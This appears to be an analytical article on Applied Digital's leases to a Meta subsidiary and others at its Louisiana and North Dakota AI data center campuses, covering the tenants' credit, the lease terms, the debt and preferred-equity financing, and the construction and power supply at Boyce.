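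The escalator looks less generous than the starting rent. Rents have risen by nearly 70% since 2020, or about 9% a year, according to *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record* (2026), a report from JLL, another property firm. The law firm Mintz (2026), summarising JLL's figures for 2025, gave an average rise of 13% that year for leases of 1 MW or more. Applied Digital has probably settled for increases of 2.4% a year at Delta Forge 1 until the early 2040s, and in return it keeps the agreed rent if the boom ends.

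### Why the renewal years are not worth $10.7 billion

If Delta Forge 1 has the same renewal terms as Polaris Forge 3, its three options also have a face value of about $10.7 billion. Even if the tenant were certain to use all three, that rent would be worth only about $2.3 billion at the start of the lease, at a 7% discount rate, and would increase the lease's present value by about half.

The tenant's freedom to choose whether to renew lowers the value further. On the 2.4% estimate, the rent in the first renewal year would be about $167 per kW per month. If market rent for such a building started at the same $117 as the lease and grew by 4% a year, it would reach about $211 by then, and Meta's subsidiary would save almost $160 million that year by renewing. If market rent stayed at $117, the renewal rent would be 43% above market, and the tenant would leave or threaten to leave to get a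 lower rent.

So Applied Digital can expect the full renewal rent mainly when another tenant would have paid more. JLL expects rising rents to let landlords charge much more as old leases expire. If the Delta Forge 1 options fix the rent and the tenant uses all three, Applied Digital will have to wait until the late 2050s to do the same.

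## Who the tenant is and how good its credit is

Applied Digital waited more than seven months after announcing the lease before it named Meta's subsidiary as the tenant, in the filing of 7 December 2026. JPMorgan credit analysts, who estimated in October what three of Applied Digital's campuses would cost to finance, had already identified Meta as the main tenant, according to Scott (2026), in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Faces $10 Billion Financing Test*. On 14 November, Bloomberg named Meta and Oracle as tenants in a story about grid costs, which Stan (2026) summarised in *Data centres demand power guarantees from Big Tech*. Meta had no comment for Bloomberg. Scott's article came out early on 7 December, about seven hours before the filing, and described the tenant as publicly unnamed.

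The filing is the better source because it is the landlord's own statement, and the landlord is answerable for it under securities law. But the earlier reports were right about Boyce, which is a reason to take them seriously about the other campuses.

### From one campus to three

Applied Digital has named Meta as the tenant only at Delta Forge 1, but its press releases link the same tenant to two more campuses. In May, the company said the tenant at Polaris Forge 3 was the same hyperscaler that had signed at Delta Forge 1. In June, Applied Digital (2026) announced a 210 MW lease worth about $5.2 billion at Delta Forge 2 and called it the third lease with "the same U.S. based investment-grade hyperscaler".

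The June release does not name the hyperscaler, but only one fits. CoreWeave is not investment grade, and the tenant at Polaris Forge 2 had leased space only there. (To reach three, Applied Digital must be counting its two Delta Forge 1 leases as one.) So Meta almost certainly has leases at all three campuses, totaling 810 MW and about $20.2 billion in base-term rent. JPMorgan's view of the tenant is consistent with this. It is less clear whether the same Meta subsidiary signed each lease.

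Faisal reported that Applied Digital described the customer for the 23 November lease only as a "tier-one" investment-grade hyperscaler. The company had advertised its repeat customer in May and June but did not mention a repeat customer in November, which is weak evidence that this tenant is a different company.

Oracle is the most likely tenant at Polaris Forge 2 in Harwood, but the evidence is much thinner than it is for Meta. Bloomberg's story possibly points to Oracle, because if Oracle was already a tenant in mid-November, it could only have been at Harwood. Oracle's credit would also explain why Applied Digital left out the word "high" there. Wisconsin makes large electricity customers with ratings below A- post collateral, and Stan reports that Oracle expected to need more than $7 billion in collateral for a campus there. However, Applied Digital was seeking its guarantees "before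 signing leases", so Oracle may have been only a prospective tenant.

### What a subsidiary's signature is worth

A parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts. If the Meta subsidiary stopped paying, Applied Digital could sue the subsidiary, but it could normally collect from Meta Platforms only through a **parent guarantee**, a promise by the parent to pay what the subsidiary does not. Without a guarantee, Applied Digital's claim is against a company that may own little besides the lease.

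If the subsidiary left after five years, it would have paid about $2.2 billion and would owe about $5.3 billion for the remaining ten, based on the earlier estimate that rent rises 2.4% a year. Under a full guarantee, Meta Platforms would have to pay the amount still owed. But many guarantees cover less. Some are capped at a fixed sum, and others shrink as the lease runs. If Meta's guarantee were capped at $1 billion, Applied Digital would have to seek the other $4.3 billion from the subsidiary or a new tenant.

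Bankruptcy law makes the guarantee even more important. When a bankrupt tenant gives up a property lease, section 502(b)(6) of the US Bankruptcy Code limits the landlord's claim for future rent to one year's rent or 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, and never more than three years. Courts disagree on whether the 15% applies to the remaining time or the remaining rent. In the five-year example, the limit would be somewhere between $700 million and $800 million, however the take-or-pay clause was worded. Even that would be an ordinary unsecured claim, which often recovers only part of its face value. The limit doesn't protect a solvent guarantor, which has to pay whatever it promised.

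Public evidence does not show whether Meta Platforms has given a guarantee. The published accounts of the December filing, by secwatch.observer and Second Order by TKN, mention none. The guarantees they do mention would protect buyers of the proposed notes and would not oblige Meta to pay rent. Three Applied Digital subsidiaries would guarantee repayment of the notes, and Applied Digital would promise to fund the building to completion.

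The guarantees in Bloomberg's story serve a different purpose. Applied Digital has asked tenants for billions of dollars in guarantees to secure power, usually to cover the cost of connecting a site to the grid. Utilities used to pay for this work and recover the money from all their customers, but they now want protection in case a data center project collapses after they have built the lines. A Meta guarantee of this kind would help Applied Digital if a project failed early, but it would not necessarily cover rent in 2035. Bloomberg did not report whether Meta agreed to one.

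The parent, Meta Platforms, probably guarantees at least some of the rent. A subsidiary set up to hold a lease rarely has its own credit rating, so "high investment-grade" presumably describes Meta, which would be odd if Meta owed nothing. Lenders putting well over a billion dollars into a building will also want to know who must pay the rent if the subsidiary doesn't. And abandoning the subsidiary would hurt Meta, which rents on two other Applied Digital campuses and needs landlords and lenders elsewhere to trust it. But none of this shows how large the guarantee is, and the "investment-grade" label is reliable only if the guarantee's terms support it.

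### How strong Meta is

When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, S&P rated the company AA- and Moody's rated it Aa3. These equivalent ratings are the fourth-highest on each agency's scale and six steps above the lowest investment-grade rating, so "high" was a fair description.

The rent is also small next to what Meta spends on its own buildings. Compton (2026), in *Meta expands Louisiana data center in $50B AI push, boosting rural community*, reported a $50 billion expansion of Meta's site in Richland Parish, also in Louisiana, to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. Delta Forge 1 adds 300 MW, or 6% of that capacity, and its estimated first-year rent of $421 million is less than 1% of the expansion's cost.

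Meta can build 5 gigawatts itself, and it is probably renting 300 MW from Applied Digital in the same state mainly for speed. Applied Digital already had a site under construction when Meta signed, and a tenant doesn't have to find land, negotiate for power or raise the money for the buildings. Renting also lets Meta leave after 15 years without having to sell or reuse a building.

Meta's own campus in Louisiana will put it in a good position to bargain with Applied Digital when the first renewal comes up. Meta's credit rating doesn't reduce this risk, because declining to renew is not a default.

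A credit rating is also a weak guide to the last years of a 15-year lease. Fifteen years before these leases, Facebook, now Meta, had not yet gone public. It has grown enormously since then, but other technology companies have declined just as far in the same length of time. Meta's huge spending on AI is a risk to its credit if the income doesn't follow. For the first several years of the lease, though, few private tenants seem safer.

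### How CoreWeave compares

CoreWeave, Applied Digital's first AI tenant, has much weaker credit. Scott reports that Moody's rated one CoreWeave loan Baa1, five steps above the company's own rating. That puts CoreWeave at Ba3, three steps below investment grade.

CoreWeave is growing very quickly and losing money. *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Stock Surges 18% But Bond Market Tells A Different Story* (Scott, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 its revenue rose 168% to $3.7 billion, but it lost $709 million. Interest expense was $846 million, or about 23% of revenue. The company had $133 billion of signed contracts still to fulfill, and it planned to spend $48 billion on equipment and construction in 2027.

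CoreWeave's bond yields reflect how lenders feel about this. A bond's yield is the return a buyer earns at the current price, so it rises when the price falls. Bonds that CoreWeave sold in June at a yield of 9.675% yielded about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The yield on its October 2031 bond briefly passed 16% that week, according to Reuters, cited in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026).

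*Applied Digital (NASDAQ: APLD) Signs Its Biggest Lease Ever* (Scott, 2026) gives the highest yield, "reportedly" close to 18% on 25 November. That is plausible because it fits the direction of the October figures, but it seems to have been a peak, since Scott puts the yield at roughly 15% by early December. A five-year bond that pays 9.675% a year sells for about 82 cents on the dollar at a 15% yield and about 73 cents at 18%.

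CoreWeave responded by ruling out new unsecured debt for now. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, quoted one analyst who called the company "a structurally challenged business". CoreWeave now prefers secured loans tied to particular customer contracts, and advance payments from customers.

Applied Digital has some protection. Data Center Frontier reports that CoreWeave refinanced the subsidiary that rents at Polaris Forge 1, with a rating of A3, and that the leases gained a $50 million letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the tenant doesn't. That rating is six steps above CoreWeave's own, so the subsidiary looks stronger than its parent.

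Both protections have limits. The rating applies to the refinancing, so it measures the chance that lenders are repaid, not the chance that the landlord gets its rent. The two are related, because the subsidiary can't earn money from its computers without a building to run them in. The $50 million letter of credit covers less than four weeks of rent, since CoreWeave's three leases average about $730 million a year.

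Scott is right that the real risk is whether CoreWeave's lenders keep supporting it, but overstates how much take-or-pay terms limit Applied Digital's direct exposure to CoreWeave. Those terms don't help if CoreWeave can't pay, and the legal limit on a landlord's claim would apply to its leases too.

The best protection is probably that CoreWeave needs the buildings. It had 250 MW running at Polaris Forge 1 on 1 October. Average rent on all three leases is about 5% of CoreWeave's latest quarterly revenue, far less than its interest bill. A bankrupt company can keep a lease if it pays any missed rent and keeps paying, and CoreWeave would have a strong reason to do so wherever its computers were earning money. If demand for AI computing collapsed, CoreWeave would lose that reason at the time Applied Digital most needed the rent.

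### What lenders pay for a better tenant

In calm markets, lenders charged Applied Digital little extra for a weaker tenant. Its June notes for a CoreWeave building cost it only a quarter of a percentage point more than its March notes for Harwood. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, called the June notes junk bonds.

By December the difference was wide. The CoreWeave loan that Moody's rated Baa1 is for $4.4 billion, and lenders priced it on 3 December to yield about 7.4%, roughly half the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. Scott attributes this to a contract with Meta, on which the lenders are relying for repayment. The same borrower therefore got two very different prices in one week, mostly because of whose money would repay the debt. (The loan is also secured on computing equipment, so Meta's name can't explain the whole gap.)

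The loan was rated four steps below Meta's October 2025 rating, even though Meta's payments support it. Meta pays CoreWeave for a service, so lenders have to consider whether CoreWeave will deliver it. Applied Digital's lenders similarly have to consider whether the landlord will finish the building at Delta Forge 1, because Meta's credit matters fully only once that work is done.

### Better credit, but more dependence on one customer

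The Delta Forge 1 leases changed Applied Digital's customer mix more than any later lease. In April, May and June, the company published the share of its contracted revenue that comes from investment-grade customers. Calculating that share from the lease values matches the published figure each time.

| After which lease | Total base-term rent | Investment-grade share | CoreWeave's share | Meta's share |
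|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris Forge 2, October 2025 | $16.0 billion | 31% | 69% | none |
| Delta Forge 1, April 2026 | $23.5 billion | 53% | 47% | 32% |
| Polaris Forge 3, May 2026 | $31.0 billion | 65% | 35% | 48% |
| Delta Forge 2, June 2026 | $36.2 billion | 70% | 30% | 56% |
| Polaris Forge 1, November 2026 | $41.6 billion | 74% | 26% | 49%, or 62% if Meta is the new tenant |

Applied Digital's current income is much less secure than the future rent shown in the table, because CoreWeave, its weakest AI tenant, is still the only one paying. A long delay in Louisiana would keep the company dependent on CoreWeave for longer.

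Chief executive Wes Cummins told Bloomberg that Applied Digital prefers a mix of 70% investment-grade tenants and 30% others. The company has capped its leasing to junk-rated "neoclouds", newer companies like CoreWeave that rent out AI computing. One reason is that utilities demand more from projects with weaker tenants. At the November total, Applied Digital could add only about $2.1 billion of rent from such tenants before their share passed 30%. At CoreWeave's average price, that rent would cover less than 80 MW, about half a standard building.

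The new leases replaced one dominant customer with another. CoreWeave's share of Applied Digital's future rent fell from 69% to about a quarter, while Meta's rose from nothing to around half or more. This clearly lowers the credit risk, because CoreWeave is far more likely than Meta to miss a payment in the next five years. But relying so heavily on Meta can hurt Applied Digital even if Meta never defaults. If Applied Digital hands over a building late, Meta can negotiate penalties while deciding whether to lease another campus, and Applied Digital would find it hard to resist its demands.

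The two biggest customers, Meta and CoreWeave, are also connected, because Meta's payments help to support CoreWeave. If Meta cut back on outside computing, Applied Digital could lose future business from Meta just as CoreWeave became less able to pay its rent in North Dakota. The table treats the two as separate risks, so it understates the dependence on Meta. Scott shows that the $10 billion Applied Digital needs is for campuses that Meta rents directly, and that a recent loan for computers in Georgia is for another landlord's site. Ed Zitron, a writer and critic of the AI industry, mistakenly posted on 4 December, in response to that loan, that Applied Digital needed the $10 billion to build for CoreWeave so that CoreWeave could serve Meta.

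The Harwood tenant could restore some balance by leasing more capacity. Its 200 MW lease came with a right of first refusal on another 800 MW there, according to Fierce Network's *Applied Digital pens $5B AI factory lease with unnamed hyperscaler*. That right gives the tenant the first chance at the space but doesn't oblige it to take any.

Meta's leases also end close together. Applied Digital plans to open Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 in 2027 and Delta Forge 2 in early 2028, all under 15-year leases. If it keeps to that schedule, the leases will start to run out in 2042 and 2043, and Meta will decide over a year or two whether to keep 810 MW.

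## How the buildings are paid for

Delta Forge 1 will cost roughly $3.6 billion to build, and Applied Digital needs most of that money before Meta's subsidiary pays any rent. Its existing businesses don't generate enough cash to cover it. In fiscal 2026, the company generated $89.7 million of cash from operations and spent $2.87 billion on property, equipment and other assets. Banks, bond buyers and Macquarie, an Australian financial group, supplied most of the difference.

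The company's debt rose from under $0.7 billion in May 2025 to about $2.7 billion at the end of February 2026, according to a balance sheet reproduced by Equibles. Scott reports that it reached $5.0 billion in May and $6.4 billion at the end of August. These figures exclude Macquarie's preferred equity, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares but doesn't count as debt.

### What a megawatt costs

The $3.6 billion figure fits JPMorgan's October estimate, reported by Scott, of about $9.7 billion in financing for the three campuses that Meta rents. The campuses total 810 MW, so the cost is about $12 million per MW, or $3.6 billion for the 300 MW at Delta Forge 1. JPMorgan's figure probably includes fees and interest during construction, but it may leave out money that Applied Digital had already spent by October. If so, the full cost is somewhat higher.

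JPMorgan's $12 million per MW covers the building and its power and cooling systems, but almost certainly not the tenant's servers, which cost far more. CoreWeave's $4.4 billion loan of 3 December is backed by roughly 60,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Scott. If each GPU needs about 2 kW, including its share of the surrounding server, they draw about 120 MW in total, and the loan alone comes to some $37 million per MW, three times JPMorgan's figure.

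### Before the lease, and after it

Lenders will advance little money against a building site without a tenant, so until a developer signs one, it relies on its own cash and small loans. Applied Digital, for example, has a $100 million facility from Macquarie Equipment Capital that it can use to find and plan sites and begin construction. The developer has to repay such loans even if no tenant comes.

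A signed lease lets Applied Digital borrow against the tenant's rent. The borrower is a **project company**, a subsidiary that owns one building or campus. For the first building at Delta Forge 1, it is APLD ComputeCo 4 LLC, a parent of the subsidiary that signed the lease. If the project fails, its lenders can take the building, but they normally have no claim on Applied Digital's other campuses. Likewise, lenders to those campuses can't claim the rent from the Louisiana campus.

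The usual next step is a **bridge loan**, a short-term loan that pays for construction until longer-term debt replaces it. Applied Digital took one out on 20 November 2026 and plans to repay it from the notes it proposed on 7 December. Second Order by TKN points out that the December filing refers to repaying the principal, "if any", so the balance could be zero or large.

Repaying a large balance on the bridge loan would leave less of the new money for the building, which is why the newsletter treats a large balance as bad news. But if the loan went into construction, it has already paid for part of the building, and repaying it doesn't make the project more expensive. A large balance would matter more if the notes failed to sell, because Applied Digital would then owe the money within months.

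An earlier bridge loan gives some idea of the terms. In May, Applied Digital borrowed $300 million for 364 days at 2.75 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans in the US (Applied Digital, 2026). The lenders had a claim on the project's assets, and the company could repay it early without a penalty. The main danger of such a loan is its short term. If a building runs late and bond buyers lose interest, the loan can fall due before the building earns enough to support new debt.

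### The two $300 million facilities announced with the lease

That May bridge loan was one of two credit facilities, each of up to $300 million, that Applied Digital mentioned when it announced the Delta Forge 1 lease. The loan was for a building in North Dakota, the third AI data center at Polaris Forge 1 (which the company later called the "fourth building"), though a reader could easily have assumed that both facilities would pay for the Louisiana campus. Applied Digital repaid the loan after about six weeks with the proceeds of its June notes.

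The other was a revolving credit facility, which lets a company borrow, repay and borrow again up to a limit. It was larger than planned. Applied Digital closed it on 29 May with $350 million committed and an option, called an accordion, to add up to $200 million (Applied Digital, 2026). By late July the lenders had committed $430 million, leaving $120 million of the accordion. The facility runs until May 2029.

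The company can use the revolving facility for projects both before and after a lease is signed, so some of the money may have gone to Boyce. Even the full $430 million would cover only about 12% of the cost of Delta Forge 1.

### The notes

Most of the money comes from **senior secured notes**, bonds that the project company repays first and backs with its assets. Buyers of the proposed Delta Forge 1 notes would have a first claim on substantially everything owned by APLD ComputeCo 4 and the three subsidiaries that guarantee the debt, secwatch.observer reports. They would also have a claim on the parent's shares in the project company. After a default, they could use that claim to take over the whole company with its lease still in place, which is worth much more to a lender than the building and used cooling equipment without the lease.

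Part of the proceeds would go into a debt service reserve account, from which the project company could pay interest if the building opened a little late. A long delay would exhaust the reserve, and Applied Digital would then have to provide the money.

The table compares the December proposal with the company's three earlier issues. An issue price of 97 means buyers paid $97 for each $100 the project company must repay. The yield to buyers reflects both the interest rate and that discount, assuming the notes run for exactly five years.

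| Date | Amount | What it pays for | Interest rate | Issue price | Yield to buyers | Yearly interest | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $2.35 billion | 250 MW for CoreWeave | 9.25% | 97 | 10.0% | $217 million | $9.4 million |
| March 2026 | $2.15 billion | 200 MW at Harwood | 6.75% | 98 | 7.2% | $145 million | $10.8 million |
| June 2026 | $1.59 billion | 150 MW for CoreWeave | 7% | 100 | 7.0% | $111 million | $10.6 million |
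| December 2026 (proposed) | $1.49 billion | 150 MW for Meta's subsidiary | Not set | Not set | Not set | Not set | $9.9 million |

The discount on the November issue cost the project company about $70 million. It sold the notes at 97% of their face value, according to *Lowenstein Represents Applied Digital in Pricing $2.35 Billion of Senior Secured Notes*, a notice from Applied Digital's law firm, Lowenstein Sandler. The project company therefore received about $2.28 billion before fees but has to repay $2.35 billion in 2030.

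Seven months later, Applied Digital borrowed for another CoreWeave building on the same campus at an interest rate three percentage points lower. The tenant was the same, so its identity can't explain the lower rate. By June the first building had been running for eight months, and CoreWeave had strengthened its promises on the older leases. Besides the letter of credit, it gave "springing" guarantees, which take effect only if specified events happen. It had also agreed in principle to move the new building's lease to a subsidiary if that subsidiary got an investment-grade rating.

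Applied Digital sold the Harwood notes in March at 98% of face value (Applied Digital, 2026). Once that discount is included, the June notes were slightly cheaper for the company than the March notes, even though the June notes relied on CoreWeave.

The November and March issues each cover two buildings, so trouble at one can affect the lenders' claim on the other. The December notes would cover only one, so their buyers would have no second building to rely on. But a delay at the other building in Boyce wouldn't reduce the rent that supports the notes.

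When Applied Digital announced the December notes on 7 December, it had not set their interest rate and warned that it might not complete the sale. It priced the Harwood notes two days after proposing them on 2 March (Applied Digital, 2026). If several weeks pass without a price for the December notes, that would suggest that buyers wanted a higher rate than the company was willing to pay.

Two other deals suggest what that rate might be. The CoreWeave loan of 3 December, which relies on payments from Meta, yielded about 7.4%. In July, Galaxy Digital, another CoreWeave landlord, sold $3.5 billion of secured notes at 9.875% to expand its Helios campus, according to Scott. Delta Forge 1 has a much stronger tenant than Helios. But the CoreWeave loan had an investment-grade rating and Applied Digital's June notes did not, so a rate below 7.4% for an unfinished building would be surprising. The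 7% rate often used to value these projects now looks optimistic.

### Macquarie's share

The notes don't cover the whole cost of a campus. JPMorgan expected debt to supply about $7.8 billion of the $9.7 billion for Meta's three campuses, or 80%. A year earlier, Applied Digital expected to borrow a smaller share, about 70% of the cost of two buildings at Ellendale, according to an *Earnings call transcript* that Investing.com published in October 2025. At $12 million per MW, one building at Delta Forge 1 costs $1.8 billion, and the proposed notes would cover 83% of it. A larger loan means the company needs less money from elsewhere, but it gives lenders less protection if costs rise or rent stops.

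Much of the remainder will probably come from Macquarie as **preferred equity**, an ownership stake with a fixed dividend whose holders are paid after lenders but before ordinary shareholders. Under a January 2025 agreement, Macquarie's funds can invest up to $5 billion. Their preferred units earn 12.75% a year, and the funds also receive 15% of the ordinary equity in the AI data center business, which leaves Applied Digital with 85%.

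The company's accounts are consistent with that dividend. Scott reports $60.1 million of preferred dividends in the quarter that ended in August. Outside investors' stake in the AI subsidiary, listed in the accounts as "redeemable noncontrolling interest", was $1.96 billion at the end of May. Four quarterly dividends of that size would equal 12.3% of the stake.

Applied Digital is paying these dividends "in kind", adding them to Macquarie's stake instead of paying cash. This helps while the buildings are under construction and earn nothing, but the unpaid balance compounds at 12.75% a year, which doubles it in less than six years.

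The stake has also grown through new investment. Applied Digital had drawn $900 million by January 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Applied Digital (NASDAQ:APLD) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results* (2026). In April, MarketBeat reported that $4.1 billion was still available for future projects. Less than two months later, the amount in the accounts was about $1.1 billion higher than the January figure. Dividends on $900 million account for only about $50 million of the increase, so most of it must be new investment.

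If nearly $2 billion of the $5 billion is now in use, about $3 billion remains, which is more than the $1.9 billion left after debt in JPMorgan's estimate. However, $5 billion is a maximum, and Macquarie presumably has to approve each new campus before it invests.

Macquarie has weaker protection than the noteholders because its preferred units rank behind the notes. If a building failed, Macquarie would recover money only after the noteholders had recovered theirs. Its dividend would keep accruing during a delay, though. If Macquarie put $310 million into one building at Delta Forge 1, a six-month delay would add about $20 million to its claim, and Applied Digital's shareholders would bear that cost.

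### The promise to finish the building

Applied Digital gives noteholders a **completion guarantee**, a promise to put in whatever money the project company needs to finish the building on time. Applied Digital (2026) gave one for the new CoreWeave building in June and offered one for Harwood in March. It would give another to buyers of the December notes.

The guarantee covers construction. It doesn't oblige Applied Digital to repay the notes if Meta's subsidiary later stops paying rent, and guarantees of this kind usually end when the building is finished. But until then it weakens the separation between projects, because a problem in Louisiana can use up cash that Applied Digital needs in North Dakota.

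A six-month delay at one building would cost $52 million in interest if the December notes paid 7%, or $69 million at 9.25%. The reserve account might cover some of this. Cost overruns could exceed that interest. If the December notes sell, the company will have guaranteed the completion of 500 MW under these three issues alone. At $12 million per MW, a 10% overrun across those buildings would cost $600 million.

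At the end of May, Applied Digital had $4.0 billion of cash on its main balance-sheet lines, but $2.4 billion of it was restricted, so the company couldn't spend it freely. The other $1.6 billion could cover a $600 million overrun, but cash would be much tighter if the company also had to start several Meta buildings before it had sold notes to fund them.

### One building at Delta Forge 1, worked through

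**Yield on cost** is a building's yearly rent, minus the landlord's running costs, divided by the cost of the building. First-year rent at Delta Forge 1 is estimated at about $420 million before running costs, or 11.7% of the building's $3.6 billion cost. If Applied Digital keeps 91% of the rent after running costs, as it did in fiscal 2026, the yield on cost is 10.6%.

The calculation for one 150 MW building uses half the campus cost and half the rent. Notes supply $1.49 billion of the $1.8 billion cost. The calculation assumes that Macquarie supplies the other $310 million at 12.75% and that the building is open for the whole year.

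| First full year, in millions | Notes at 7% | Notes at 8% | Notes at 9.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | $210 | $210 | $210 |
| Running costs | $19 | $19 | $19 |
| Interest on the notes | $104 | $119 | $138 |
| Macquarie's dividend | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Left over | $47 | $32 | $14 |

The last column differs by $1 million from the sum of its parts because of rounding. In every case, Macquarie would get 15% of what is left through its ordinary equity, so Applied Digital would get between $12 million and $40 million a year. Applied Digital would still have to pay head-office costs from that, and the table doesn't account for tax or wear on the building.

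The interest rate matters so much because shareholders are paid last. Moving from 7% to 9.25% raises the yearly interest by a third but cuts the amount left over by 70%. The noteholders are in a much better position, because rent after running costs is about 1.4 times their interest even at 9.25%, and more than 1.8 times at 7%.

Macquarie's money costs 12.75%, more than the building's initial yield of 10.6%. It makes sense for Applied Digital only because each dollar lets the project company borrow almost five more at a lower rate. The project's finances should improve over time because the rent probably rises by 2.4% a year while the interest on the notes is fixed. By the fifth year, the building would earn about $19 million more after running costs than in the first.

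### What could change in 2031

The lease runs for 15 years, but the proposed notes fall due in 2031. If Applied Digital paid only interest until then, it would still owe $1.49 billion on the building and would have to borrow again to repay it, with about 11 years left on the lease.

The new debt would probably be cheaper, because the building would be finished, with no construction risk left, and Meta's subsidiary would have been paying rent for about four years. Each percentage point off the rate would save about $15 million a year.

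But lenders in 2031 would also have fewer years of committed rent to rely on. After running costs, rent from the building would be about $210 million in the fifth year. Using the same present-value formula as for the lease, the remaining 11 years of rent would be worth:

- about $1.75 billion at 7%
- about $1.56 billion at 9.25%
- about $1.37 billion at 12%

The break-even rate is about 10.2%. Above that, the remaining rent couldn't repay the full $1.49 billion, and Applied Digital would have to put in more money or find a lender willing to take the risk that the tenant won't renew.

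Even at 7% interest, repaying the debt in equal instalments over those 11 years would take about $199 million a year, nearly all the rent left after running costs in the fifth year. Applied Digital could put off repayment by paying only interest for another five years, but by 2036 the remaining rent, discounted at 7%, would be worth only about $1.2 billion, roughly $300 million less than the debt. Some of the "left over" line in the earlier table is therefore not profit, because it has to repay the notes before the early 2040s, unless shareholders are content to depend on Meta renewing its lease.

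Other buildings would need new debt as well as Delta Forge 1. The March, June and December issues, totaling $5.23 billion, all fall due in 2031. The $2.35 billion from November 2025 falls due in 2030. If the company borrows the rest of JPMorgan's $7.8 billion on five-year terms, it will have to refinance almost $14 billion between 2030 and 2032. A bad year in the bond market could therefore affect every campus, even if the tenants pay reliably.

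### How much of the spread is locked in

Chief executive Wes Cummins explained on CNBC on 18 November how Applied Digital makes money. Scott quotes him as saying that the company earns yields in the "low double digits" from customers and borrows at around 7%, and that "we take the spread in between in locked in contracts".

The numbers for Delta Forge 1 support the first part, since a yield of 10.6% after running costs, or 11.7% before them, fits "low double digits". But the spread is smaller than it sounds because about a sixth of the money, the preferred equity, probably costs 12.75%. If the notes pay 7%, the notes and preferred equity together cost an average of 8.0%, which leaves a first-year spread of about 2.6 points. If the notes pay 9.25%, the spread is only 0.8 points.

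The claim that the spread is "locked in" is the weaker one, because the tenant's rent is fixed for 15 years but the interest rate is fixed for only about five. At Delta Forge 1, neither the loan nor its rate had been settled when Cummins spoke. Scott argues that the spread works only if the interest rate on new debt is closer to the rate on the June notes than to the 9.25% on the November 2025 notes. That is slightly too strong. At 9.25%, the building would still cover its financing costs, but shareholders would earn very little for the risk of building it.

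Critics are more immediately concerned about how much the company still has to raise. On 2 November, Cummins said that roughly 800 MW needed funding, which almost exactly matches the 810 MW at Meta's three campuses. Applied Digital signed a lease for another 150 MW on 23 November, so the unfunded total is now probably about 960 MW. Selling the December notes would bring it back to about 810 MW.

Chief financial officer Saidal Mohmand expects to finish financing Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 in the first quarter of 2027, and Delta Forge 2 in the second. The schedule is tight for Boyce, where the first computers are due by the middle of that year. Scott warns that total obligations could exceed $16 billion. That figure adds the whole $10 billion still needed to existing debt. Under JPMorgan's split, debt would be closer to $14 billion, and about $2 billion more would come from Macquarie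 or shareholders.

Ed Zitron's warning of "collapse" if the fundraising fails goes further than the debt's structure supports. Noteholders at Polaris Forge 1 would still have CoreWeave's rent, and lenders to the Louisiana project couldn't seize the Polaris campus. Applied Digital's shareholders have no such protection, and would own a company with unfinished buildings, guarantees to honour and tenants that might be entitled to leave because of the delay.

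The other complaint is dilution. When a company issues new shares, each existing share represents a smaller part of the business. Applied Digital's shares outstanding rose 28% in the year to May 2026, from 225 million to 288 million. An investor who owned 1% of the company at the start of that year and bought no more shares owned about 0.78% at the end. Some of the new shares went to employees as stock awards, so not all of them were issued to pay for buildings.

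Selling shares to fill the rest of the funding gap would cost existing holders far more. At the closing price of $14.49 on 4 December, raising $1.9 billion would take about 131 million new shares, or 46% of the number outstanding in May. Raising the whole amount from Macquarie's preferred equity would avoid issuing those shares, but the dividend would be about $240 million a year.

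## Building and powering the campus at Boyce, Louisiana

Interest on the debt for Delta Forge 1 will build up whether or not the campus is open, so it matters a lot how soon Applied Digital can hand over working buildings. In December 2025 the company paid $26.9 million for 672 acres of bare land beside Interstate 49, near facilities of Cleco, the local electric utility, according to Rapides Parish Journal's *Construction at Boyce data center site along I-49*. That is about $40,000 an acre, and less than 1% of the campus's $3.6 billion cost. Site work began in January 2026, and by March drivers on the interstate could see graded earth, mobile offices and a large white tent.

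Sources give three different acreages for the site. The whole purchase is 672 acres. In its April announcement, Applied Digital put the site at "more than 500" acres, which is accurate but vague. Louisiana Economic Development's *Central Louisiana Secures $3.6 Billion Applied Digital AI Factory Campus* gives about 300 acres, for the first two buildings alone. The company may have used 500 because it can't build on every acre it owns, but it hasn't explained the number.

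That leaves roughly 370 acres, which would hold another 370 MW of computers at the first phase's density of one megawatt per acre. Land is cheap compared with everything else on a campus like this, and electricity is much harder to get, so the spare acres are weak evidence of whether Applied Digital will expand.

### From cleared land to rent

Builders first clear, drain and level the ground, then pour foundations and put up the shell. Meanwhile, the utility runs high-voltage lines to the site, where a substation lowers the voltage for the buildings. Inside, electricians install transformers, backup generators, batteries and switchgear (the switches and breakers that route power). Other crews fit the pumps, pipes and heat exchangers for cooling.

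Engineers then test each machine alone and afterwards the whole building together, using banks of electric heaters in place of the computers. They cut the grid supply to check that the batteries carry the load until the generators start. A fault at this stage can delay the work by weeks. Applied Digital can hand over a data hall and start charging rent only after the hall passes.

The building shell can usually be finished quickly. The grid connection tends to take longest, followed by delivery of large electrical equipment. Buyers of high-voltage transformers have often had to wait two years or more. A developer can shorten that wait by ordering early. Applied Digital uses one standard 150 MW design, so it can presumably order equipment before it knows which campus will need it first.

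Meta's own campus in Richland Parish gives an idea of how long new power plants can take. State regulators approved three gas plants with a combined 2,262 MW for it in August 2025, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025), and Entergy, the local utility, plans to open them in late 2028 and 2029. The Boyce project is far smaller, but if new plants for it took anywhere near as long, Delta Forge 1 could open in 2027 only by using existing ones.

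### Where the electricity will come from

Cleco (2026) confirmed on 26 May that it would supply the campus. The demand could reach 430 MW, which would be the largest single load Cleco has served, according to Baton Rouge Business Report's *Cleco’s $3.6B data center deal could reshape central Louisiana’s energy landscape*. The "430 MW" Applied Digital gave for the campus in April is therefore almost certainly utility power, with no vacant 130 MW for another tenant.

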